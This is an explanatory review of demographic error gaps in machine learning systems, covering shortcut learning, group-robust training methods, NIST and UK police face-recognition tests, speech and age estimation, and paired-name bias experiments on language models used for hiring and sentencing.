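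The background alone gives the right answer for most of these images, and misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land would add only 1.2 percentage points to a model's average error. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image model until it classified every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images with the same mix of the four bird and background combinations, its accuracy was 97.3% overall but 60.0% on the worst combination. The model had presumably memorised the exceptions without learning to ignore the background.

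The same thing happens with photographs of people. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. A model trained to recognise blond hair classified 94.8% of test images correctly overall, but 41.1% for the combination of hair colour and gender on which it did worst.

Some shortcuts improve the ordinary test score. D'Amour and colleagues cite work by Winkler and colleagues on a skin-lesion model that relied heavily on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, so a model trained to get the best possible score would have to use the ink. Developers would have to change the data or the training objective to fix this, because retraining with a new random seed would not help.

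Some shortcuts add little to a model's accuracy, and how much the model relies on them can depend on the random seed used in training. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions were about equally accurate, but they differed in how closely they linked occupations to gender. The correlation between those links and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

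### New places and new proportions

Waterbirds is artificial. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. It separates subpopulation shift, for which it reports worst-group accuracy, from domain generalization, in which the test data come from hospitals, cameras or users absent from training.

In one dataset, the task is to find tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes. A model trained on images from three hospitals was right 93.2% of the time on further images from those hospitals and 70.3% of the time on images from a new one. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes a repeat of this experiment in which accuracy was 96.6% at the familiar hospitals and 78.7% and 67.3% at two new ones. Both experiments used an older kind of network, so the figures are only weak evidence about the best current systems.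 But *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift* (2026) reports that large pretrained models with good results on familiar data did not always have good results on new data.

WILDS includes a subpopulation shift task in which models detect toxic online comments, grouped by the demographic identities the comments mention. Accuracy was 92.2% on average and 56.0% for the worst group.

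Accuracy can drop on new data because that data is harder, rather than because it differs from the training data. Wheat heads, for instance, are harder to detect in regions where wheat grows more densely. Koh and colleagues therefore trained one model on European fields and another on a mixture that included North American ones, and tested both on North American fields. The first scored 49.6% and the second 63.3%. Because the test was the same, the difference comes from the training data. The headline figures for tumours don't include this kind of comparison.

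The two problems can also make each other worse. When models identified land use from satellite images, the accuracy gap between world regions appeared only if the test images came from later years than the training images. A developer who compared regions using images from the training years would have missed the gap.

WILDS cannot show how common large drops are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets that had them. They left out datasets where the drops were modest, including several based on Amazon and Yelp reviews. They also found little sign of underspecification. Apart from two datasets scored on small groups, results varied between runs by an average of 2.6 points on new data and 2.0 on familiar data. This may be because they trained models on data from several hospitals or places and used data from another to choose between models, which leaves fewer rules that fit.

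### Whether more data from a group removes its error gap

A system can make more errors on a group even when the training data contain many of its members. Koh and colleagues found this in records of New York police stops, using models that predicted whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. The models did worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops, and training specifically on the worst-served groups did not reduce the disparities. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records for these groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. If so, more records of the same kind would not help.

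In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested how a group's share of the training data affects a model's accuracy for that group. They trained a model on a random part of a dataset, then fine-tuned copies of it on sets of equal size in which the group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They repeated this for many pairs of groups in four datasets: coloured digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. The X-ray model was equally accurate for old patients whether its fine-tuning set contained only old patients or none. But the skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning set had none from that source.

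Three common explanations did not consistently predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data: that the group had been rare in the original data, that the model had started out less accurate for it, or that the condition was unusually rare or common in it. Alloula and colleagues propose a different explanation. A model converts each input into a list of numbers, then calculates its answer from that list in a final step. If sick patients in two groups produce similar lists, and healthy patients do too, what the model learns from one group also works for the other.

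When a model was trained to sort digits into odd and even, changing the share of red and green digits in the training data made almost no difference to accuracy, because the model could ignore color. But accuracy on digits over 5 fell sharply as their share fell, since a model can't learn that 7 is odd from examples of 1 and 3.

Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit for models that differ only in the final step. Among people with the same right answer, let ε be the total variation distance between two groups' lists, meaning the largest difference in how often they fall into any given set. Changing each group's share of the training data can then change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, the limit is four percentage points. For digits over and under 5, the average distance was 0.17, which gives a limit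 of 34 points and rules out very little.

The explanation therefore rests mainly on the experiments. Across the datasets, the groups whose lists differed more were more sensitive to their share of the data. When the researchers trained a model to make the lists more alike, this sensitivity fell, though it was already slight. When they then fine-tuned two large X-ray models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing it by X-ray angle or imaging procedure raised average group accuracy by two or three points.

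A large group dominates the average error, but according to these results, this harms a small group only if the two need different rules. The results have limits. In the main experiments, the model had already seen members of every group before fine-tuning, and the effects were up to ten times as steep when researchers trained all of the model's parameters. The groups were also coarse, so comparing white with non-white patients could hide a benefit for one ethnic group. Alloula and colleagues warn that someone could misuse their findings to avoid paying for data on marginalised groups.

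Even where the mix of groups in the training data matters, equal shares may not be the best target. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, trained models on 343 mixes of four groups in each of four datasets, and tested them with all groups counted equally. Many unbalanced mixes did as well as the balanced one, and some did better.

Pan and colleagues also derived a formula for the change in mix that should raise average group accuracy fastest, given how easily a model can detect each feature. They tested it on artificial bird images, starting from an unbalanced mix that gave a worst-group accuracy of 37.6%. Repeating images until the groups were equal in size changed this to 36.6%, while repeating them to match the formula's mix raised it to 54.1%. They also tried discarding images to balance the groups, but their figures for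 that test can't be right, since the average across groups is lower than the worst group's accuracy. They chose the starting mix because they expected from their theory that balancing would work poorly there, so the test shows that balancing can fail but not how often it does.

### Reweighting and resampling

Developers who can't collect more data can change how much each example counts. To reweight, they label every training example with its group and multiply its error by a weight, usually one divided by the group's share of the data. Each waterbird on land then gets a weight of about 86. Training minimises the weighted average, in which all groups count equally. Developers can get a similar effect by resampling, which means either repeating examples from small groups (oversampling) or discarding examples from large ones (undersampling).

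Sagawa and colleagues compared standard training, resampling with equal shares, and a method called group DRO. In their third dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models can use a shortcut, because words like "never" usually accompany contradictions.

| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | Equal resampling | Group DRO |
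|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Resampling greatly improved results on the two image tasks, though it lowered average accuracy by about two points. It slightly worsened results on the language task, where Sagawa and colleagues think it gave too much weight to a rare group and too little to the others.

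Oversampling also adds no new information. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained skin-disease models on data with at most 100 images from one sex. Oversampling narrowed the gap between the sexes only slightly. Adding synthetic images, generated to match a chosen diagnosis and sex, increased the share of dangerous conditions the model caught. The relative increase over a standard model was 27.3% on familiar data and 63.5% on images from Australia.

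A variant that takes less computation, called deep feature reweighting, trains a model normally, then retrains only its final step on a small balanced set. It often works because the earlier steps have already extracted the useful features, but the final step gives too much weight to the shortcut. In Pan and colleagues' tests on CelebA, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.5%, and three related methods reached between 81% and 86%.

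### Training for the worst group

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, minimises the average error of whichever group currently has the highest, instead of the average over everyone:

minimise, over all models, the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ

Here L₁ is the average training loss for group 1, and so on for m groups. Loss is the numerical size of the model's errors. The procedure has four steps:

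1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Take an example from a random group and calculate its loss.
3. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small number, and rescale all the weights so they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight, and return to step 2.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.1. After one example from each, the weights are about 0.475 and 0.525. The second group's weight keeps growing as long as its loss stays higher. Group DRO adjusts the weights in response to the losses, whereas reweighting by group size fixes them in advance, so a small group that is easy to learn gets as much extra weight as an equally small group that is hard to learn.

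But group DRO does not always help. Sagawa and colleagues found that, with ordinary settings, it had the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA as standard training, 41.1%. The model had fitted every training image almost perfectly, so almost no loss remained in any group for the method to reduce. Stopping training early raised the figure to 88.3%, and a strong penalty on large model weights raised it to 86.7%. Neither measure helped standard training, where average accuracy stayed high but accuracy on the rare group fell.

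Group DRO targets changes in the proportions of known groups, and Koh and colleagues found that it did little for new places.

| WILDS task | What changes | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (worst group) | Group proportions | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Tumours (average accuracy) | New hospital | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Land use (worst region) | Later years and regional proportions | 32.3% | 30.8% |

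Recent results are also mixed. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 74.5% for group DRO on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, close to its average of 78.9%. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), which tests models that assign codes and sub-codes, standard group DRO reduced the average loss across groups but lowered the F1 score, which combines missed and wrong codes, by 2.11 points for codes and 1.35 for sub-codes. Improving what the method minimises therefore does not guarantee better answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues had already found mixed results in *Change is Hard* (2023). They trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets, and the methods helped with some kinds of subpopulation shift but not others.

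### Group labels and the choice of model

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and deep feature reweighting needs labels for its balanced set. Hospitals may not record ethnicity, and researchers can't label examples for a shortcut they haven't noticed. Some methods try to infer the groups. One trains a first model, treats the examples it gets wrong as a stand-in for the neglected group, and gives them more weight in a second round of training. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes other methods that label a few examples by group and estimate the labels for the rest. The first approach can also give more weight to mislabeled examples, since the first model will get many of those wrong too.

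Group labels also matter when developers choose which of many trained models to release, because choosing by average accuracy can discard the model that is most accurate for the worst group. Wang and colleagues found that even choosing by worst-group accuracy can fail if developers do it before retraining the final step, because a model that looks poor may contain good features. They retrained each candidate before choosing and also used a new way of inferring groups. Their average worst-group accuracy on three datasets was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. They took the earlier results from published papers with differing set-ups, so some of the three-point gain may have other causes. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", worked surprisingly well without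 group labels.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested correction methods under conditions closer to medical practice. Data was scarce, and a very strong shortcut was also present in the validation data, which developers use to choose between models. They tested the methods that need group labels with both true labels and labels from an automated tool, which performed poorly when the small groups were tiny. The most consistent method added altered copies of training images to break the link between shortcut and answer, though Bender had helped to develop that method. Choosing between models was unreliable because the validation data contained so few examples from the small groups. If a group has ten validation images, one image changes its measured accuracy by ten percentage points, which is more than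 the difference between most of the methods. Even a model chosen well on such data may not stay fair at another hospital.

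## Benchmark tests of face, voice and age recognition

Benchmark tests measure finished systems, including commercial ones whose training data outsiders cannot inspect, whereas the training experiments used models built for research. Testers run every system on the same labelled photographs or recordings and count its errors for each demographic group. The results are good evidence of how large the gaps are on that material, but they reveal little about the causes. The error rates apply to a police search or to face recognition at a shop entrance only if the pictures there resemble those in the test.

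### One-to-one matching and one-to-many search

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, then compares two such lists to produce a similarity score. In one-to-one matching, which phones and passport gates use, it accepts two photographs as the same person if the score reaches a threshold. In one-to-many search, it compares one photograph with a database and returns possible matches, as when police look for a suspect among people they have arrested.

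If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner tries again, but if it accepts a stranger, the owner may lose money or private data. When a system searches for a face, the people affected by an error depend on the purpose of the search. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives examples. If police search for a face from a crime scene and miss the right person, a guilty person benefits and the public loses. If a stadium checks everyone at the gate against a watchlist, a false positive may get an innocent visitor thrown out. A casino looking for big spenders might give free drinks to a wrongly matched guest.

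Errors too rare to matter in one-to-one matching can be common in a search, because the software has to reject everyone in the database when the person is not in it. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is f and the database holds N faces, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, or roughly N × f when that product is small. In a hypothetical NIST example, the database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. A search for a woman who is not in the database has about an 18% chance of returning someone, compared with 0.8% for a man. Most of the false matches involve women, though they make up a fifth of the database. The formula does not fit every product, since some developers adjust scores based on the rest of the database or avoid comparing every face.

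Investigators can also run a search with no threshold and ask for, say, the 50 most similar faces. If the person they are searching for isn't in the database, the search returns 50 wrong candidates, whatever that person's demographic group, and a human reviewer has to reject them all.

### Gender Shades and the NIST study of 2019

*Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made error gaps in face software widely known. They tested how accurately programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft then balanced its training data and quickly improved its results for Black women, according to the Federation of American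 Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026).

These figures are for guessing someone's gender from one photograph. Many people cited them as evidence about face recognition, which is the different task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019) measured demographic gaps in recognition itself. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, visa photographs, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures taken at border crossings. Where the files did not record race, the researchers used country of birth instead and chose countries with little long-distance immigration.

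False positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. With the application portraits, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. They were usually two to five times as high for women as for men, and were higher for children and the elderly. False negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three.

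False positives and false negatives have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false positive rates differ when an algorithm's scores run higher for one group than for another, as in the earlier example of two clinics with different scanners. Since nearly every operator applies one fixed threshold, the shift produces unequal error rates even when the photographs are excellent. False negatives depend far more on the photograph. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed, and a camera at the wrong height captures very tall or short people at an angle. In the mugshots, taken under standard lighting, Black people had the lowest false negative rates. In the border pictures, taken more hastily, false negative rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, which a test on mugshots alone would have missed.

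For some algorithms developed in Asia, however, NIST reported no dramatic difference in false positives between Asian and white faces in one-to-one matching. Patrick Grother, who led the study, suggested that the developers' training data might be the reason. That would fit the experiments in which models did badly on groups that were rare in training and needed different rules, but the NIST team did not train any algorithms or investigate causes.

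For one-to-many search, the team used a single FBI collection of 1.6 million mugshots and found higher false positive rates for African American women. But algorithms from six developers, including the French company Idemia and the Japanese company NEC, showed no detectable gaps, and some of these were also among the most accurate.

### NIST's current tables

NIST still tests the algorithms that developers submit. Its table for one-to-one matching, last updated in March 2025, covers comparisons between photographs of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that about one comparison in 33,000 produces a false match overall.

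The Federation of American Scientists analysed this table and found a very large gap in the most accurate algorithm, the one that least often missed a true match. Among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, it wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000. Among West African women over 65, it wrongly matched about one pair in 50, and the Federation put the ratio between the two rates at 358. Across the ten most accurate algorithms, the average false positive rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35.

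The factor of 358 compares the extremes of many small groups, so chance probably inflates it. Clerical errors may inflate it too. If an official files one person's photograph under two names, a correct match counts as a false one, and these errors may be more common in some countries than in others. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation's researchers in a private conversation that the company sees a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups in practice. His figure is much weaker evidence than NIST's figures, which come from more than a billion comparisons, but it may be right for the company's own product and customers.

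A ratio of error rates is also incomplete without the rates themselves. If a new version cuts the error rate from 2% to 1% for men and from 4% to 2% for women, the gap falls from two percentage points to one, but the ratio stays at two. The ratio may hardly matter for unlocking phones once both rates are tiny, but a police search compares a face with many others in a database, so even tiny rates can produce many errors.

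The one-to-many test, which NIST described in December 2025, uses 858,098 visa-style photographs to search a database of 727,975 border pictures. The subjects are men and women from four regions. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who are not in the database return a false match, then measures the false match rate for the other groups. In its guide, NIST highlights one algorithm whose rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and another whose rate for every group is at most three times that baseline.

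Part of the 200-fold difference comes from the database, which holds 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European ones. A search for an East Asian woman therefore has about 3.4 times as many opportunities for a false match. Adjusting for this leaves a roughly 60-fold difference per comparison. NIST therefore warns against applying these rates to other databases, though the table allows a fair comparison between algorithms on this one. NIST advises buyers to test their own system and set the threshold for the group with the most false positives.

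### The British police database

British police search for suspects among photographs of people they have detained. They run about 25,000 searches a month of some 19 million such images in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software they used was a 2020 version of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan, which the company had since improved several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

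*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of this version by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The 401 subjects were extras and actors from agencies, and police cadets under 18. They posed for custody-style portraits, smartphone pictures like those an officer might take, ordinary camera pictures and selfies. The database held about 180,000 filler images, which were real custody photographs of about 116,000 other people, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

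In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a portrait of the subject. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of these searches. In another 3,914 searches, the testers left the subject out of the database, so anyone the software returned was a false match. The false positive identification rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one person.

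| Threshold | Right person missed | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the overall rate was 2.7%, but rates varied widely between groups. At 0.9, the software made no false matches but missed more people, and results again differed between groups.

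| Group | People | False positive identification rate at 0.8 (standard error) | Right person missed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 168 | 0.04% (0.04) | 8.7% |
| Asian | 98 | 4.0% (1.1) | 2.1% |
| Black | 111 | 5.5% (1.5) | 13.1% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% (2.6) | 9.9% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% (0.3) | 17.0% |

Each figure is based on few people. The 60 Black women supplied about ten photographs each, and if the software confuses a woman with someone in one photograph, it will often do so in the others. The standard error accounts for this and gives a plausible range of roughly 5% to 15% for Black women. The figure for white people seems to come from a single false match. The 60 women, who were volunteers from London agencies and cadet units, may also differ from the women police search for. But differences as large as those between white people and the other two groups, or between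 Black women and Black men, would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The test therefore establishes that this version of the software had a large gap on these photographs, but the size of the gap remains uncertain.

The Home Office reported that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police used. In the laboratory's results, it reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps in false positives were large. A threshold of 0.9 would have removed those false positives, but the software would have missed about one person in twelve. Police leaders raised the threshold for a time, then reversed the change.

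The laboratory also examined whom false matches harm. A false match can make someone in the database a suspect in a case that has nothing to do with them, but it doesn't directly affect the unknown person in the crime-scene picture. At a threshold of 0.7, when the testers gave equal weight to searches for each of the six groups, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 4%, although the filler images included about as many white men as Black women. With no threshold, the shares still differed, at 20% and 13%.

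The mix of people whom police search for also affects who appears among the wrong candidates. The testers reweighted the results to match arrests in England and Wales, where white men account for about 69% of arrests in these six groups, Asian men for 7% and Black women for 1%. At a threshold of 0.7, white men made up 29% of the top-ranked wrong candidates, Asian men 27% and Black women 9%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can affect the demographic balance more than the algorithm does. This holds for the total number of Black women in the lists, which fell steeply, but on these figures their share of the wrong candidates was still about nine times their share of arrests.

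The test was easier than real use in two ways. The subjects' faces were large and mostly sharp, while police often search with images from CCTV, doorbell cameras or social media. The national database also has about a hundred times as many images as the test database. If the software compares faces one at a time, each search has about a hundred times as many chances of a false match at the same threshold, though the effect on each group depends on who is in the database. Police rely on trained operators and investigating officers to reject wrong candidates, but the laboratory did not test how well they do this.

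### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought an algorithm from Idemia for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on the same 401 people. The lowest score for two photographs of the same person was 3,981, and the highest for photographs of different people was 3,051. Any threshold between those scores produced no errors for any group, so the laboratory judged the algorithm equitable at those settings.

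A perfect score on an easy test is hard to interpret, because a test that produces no errors cannot reveal a gap between groups. Zero false matches among 60 Black women is also consistent, at the usual confidence level, with up to 5% of Black women having a photograph that would cause one. The laboratory therefore also looked at thresholds low enough to produce some errors, which allows a fairer comparison with the old software.

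| False positive identification rate | Cognitec at 0.8 | Idemia at 2,212 | Idemia at 2,010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% | 3.8% |

Black women still had the highest rate, but it was about three times the rate for white women, compared with about a hundred times for Cognitec. The ethnic differences for Idemia were small enough to be due to chance. The improvement therefore does not come only from the ease of the test. At a very strict threshold, where the algorithm missed 5% of people overall, it missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men, a difference that chance would produce about one time in 25.

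According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this test, officials will use the results to choose the settings and will monitor the service in use. Monitoring matters because the same 401 faces have now been used to test several products, and a threshold that separates these people perfectly in good pictures may not separate other people in poor ones. The laboratory first used the faces to test NEC's software in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), and police reported no variation between groups in that software's searches of still photographs either.

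### Whether the best algorithms have closed the gap

Industry groups interpret NIST's work optimistically. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses that the 2019 study found no detectable differences in false positives for six suppliers, and argues that this would be impossible if bias were inherent in the technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued much the same in 2020. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in most of NIST's latest one-to-many scenarios, including a search of 12 million mugshot identities, and in the top tier for fairness in false positives.

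Face recognition systems do not have to have large gaps between demographic groups. NIST's samples were big enough to make a finding of "undetectable" meaningful, and the British comparison supports the same conclusion. But accurate algorithms can still have large gaps. The factor of 358 belongs to the most accurate one-to-one algorithm in the March 2025 table. Not all developers have narrowed their gaps over time, either. The Federation of American Scientists followed eight companies through successive versions. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced their ratios by region, sex and age, SenseTime's rose, and the others had mixed results. A buyer also has to choose a good algorithm and keep it up to date, which the British police had not done.

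The Federation's main objection is that NIST tests on passport-style portraits, mugshots and border pictures, while the cases that lead to wrongful arrests often start from a grainy surveillance image. Accuracy falls quickly as conditions worsen. The algorithm that did best on mugshots missed about one person in 500 there, but about one in 30 when matching pictures from an airport-style kiosk to visa photographs, and surveillance images are harder still. The Federation cites some evidence that gaps between groups widen as the task gets harder. If one group's error rate stayed 20 times another's while the overall rate rose from one in 100,000 to one in 100, a difference that nobody would notice could become a serious one.

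NIST is more cautious, noting that gaps in false positives appear even in excellent photographs. Poor image quality may widen or narrow those gaps depending on the algorithm, but nobody has yet measured this properly. Researchers would need a large set of surveillance images of people whose identity, age, sex and ethnicity they know, and no such set exists on the scale of NIST's. Until one does, the good results for the best algorithms apply to border control and mugshot searches. They are still a reason to prefer one product over another for searches that start from CCTV images, but they don't show how large its error gap would be in those searches.

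### Speech recognition

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested speech recognition services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The speakers came from different places and talked about different things, but the gap was just as large when the researchers compared Black and white speakers saying identical phrases. The researchers therefore attributed it to how the systems processed sounds rather than to vocabulary or grammar.

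The companies have replaced those systems, so the 2020 figures no longer describe their current products. Newer tests usually cover only one trained version of each system, and the difference in error rates between groups may be due in large part to the random seed used in training, as Ginjala and colleagues found. That version's error rates still matter to a customer who will use only that version, but the next update needs a new test.

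### Age estimation

Websites and shops increasingly use software that estimates a person's age from a photograph. The software doesn't need to identify the person, so the results for face recognition do not apply to it. Developers usually report the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which the estimates are wrong. Shops care more about the two errors at the age threshold, accepting a child and rejecting an adult.

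NIST also tests age estimation systems. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* (2026) reports that Innovatrics brought its mean absolute error for East African men and women below 3.5 years, and that Cognitec reduced its error for East African women. Entrust's Onfido algorithm had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women, the lowest NIST had recorded for them, and 12.8% for men, the second-lowest. Even a leading system therefore made this error about twice as often for men.

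Age-estimation software can have a small average error in every group and still have different error rates at the threshold. Suppose a shop lets customers buy alcohol without showing identification if the software estimates that they are 25 or over. Its estimates for 17-year-olds average 17 in one group and 19 in another, and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of three years in both. The mean absolute errors are about 2.4 and 2.9 years, both well below NIST's yellow mark. But 0.4% of 17-year-olds in the first group would pass, compared with 2.3% in the second, which is nearly six times the rate.

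Australia commissioned its Age Assurance Technology Trial before barring under-16s from holding social media accounts. The trial's organisers reported in 2025 that the systems' performance was broadly consistent across demographic groups, including Indigenous Australians, even though developers had little training data on Indigenous people. The error rates for 15- and 16-year-olds in each group are the useful figures for a law with a cut-off at 16, but measuring them precisely for Indigenous Australians requires testing many teenagers from a small population.

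## Paired-input experiments on language models

A benchmark test needs a right answer for every photograph or recording. Many requests to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no such answer. Nobody can look up whether a particular applicant deserved an interview, for example. Researchers can still send a model the same request twice, changing only a name, a dialect or a stated background, and compare the answers. If the change should not matter, a consistent difference between the answers is evidence of unequal treatment.

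### From job applications to prompts

Economists developed this method to study employers. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that fictitious applicants in Boston and Chicago with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a smaller gap. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts that gap at 1.6 percentage points after adjusting for employer and occupation, and uses the same design to test 14 language models.

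Each model received 24,024 pairs of applicants, identical except for their names, and answered yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs. It said yes only to the applicant with the White name in 953 of these and only to the applicant with the Black name in 443, so the gap in yes rates is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. If names had no effect, the 1,396 pairs would split about evenly.

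A model may also answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which one clinical system changed its decision in 8.7% of repeats, and in 17.9% when the decision involved controlled drugs. So if 10% of a model's answers change when researchers swap a patient's sex, the swap may not have caused any of those changes. To find out, researchers have to repeat the unchanged prompt too, or check whether the changes mostly go one way.

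### Dialect and résumé ranking in earlier models

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) varied the dialect of a text without ever mentioning race. The researchers paired 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, with versions in standard American English. In one pair, the first version says that bad dreams "be feelin too real" and the second that they "feel too real". The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability that a language model assigned to next words such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

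"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" (Hofmann et al., 2024) tested 12 versions of five language models, the newest of which was GPT-4. The models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they favoured conviction 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they favoured a death sentence 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These results show that dialect can change a model's output, but they don't measure how often it would change a real verdict, because no court decides cases this way.

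The models' answers were very different when the prompt named the group. GPT-4's top words for African Americans included "intelligent" and "ambitious", but its top words for speakers of the dialect included "suspicious" and "aggressive". Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. GPT-3.5's stereotypes about the named group were much more favourable than GPT-3's, but its stereotypes about speakers of the dialect were not clearly better.

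Wilson and Caliskan, also in 2024, studied résumé ranking by changing the first name on each résumé. They used embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that software can find the résumés closest to a job description. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) report in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that the three models in that study favoured female names in 11.1% of cases. Some of the remaining cases may have been ties, so the figure does not show how often the models favoured male names.

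### When instructions against bias stop working

Tamkin et al. (2023) and Veldanda et al. (2023) found that simply telling the model not to discriminate remedied bias in hiring prompts. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether this still works when the prompt is closer to what an employer might write.

The experiment used 111 résumés from information technology workers, giving each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White, male or female candidate. The model's task was to recommend for or against an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fair hiring. Two of the four explicitly warned against both favouring and harming disadvantaged groups.

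With simple prompts, the instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates to about two percentage points or less in all four open models, whose internal workings the researchers could inspect. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three leading commercial models at the time, had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

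Asking the commercial models to write out their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, instruction and context.

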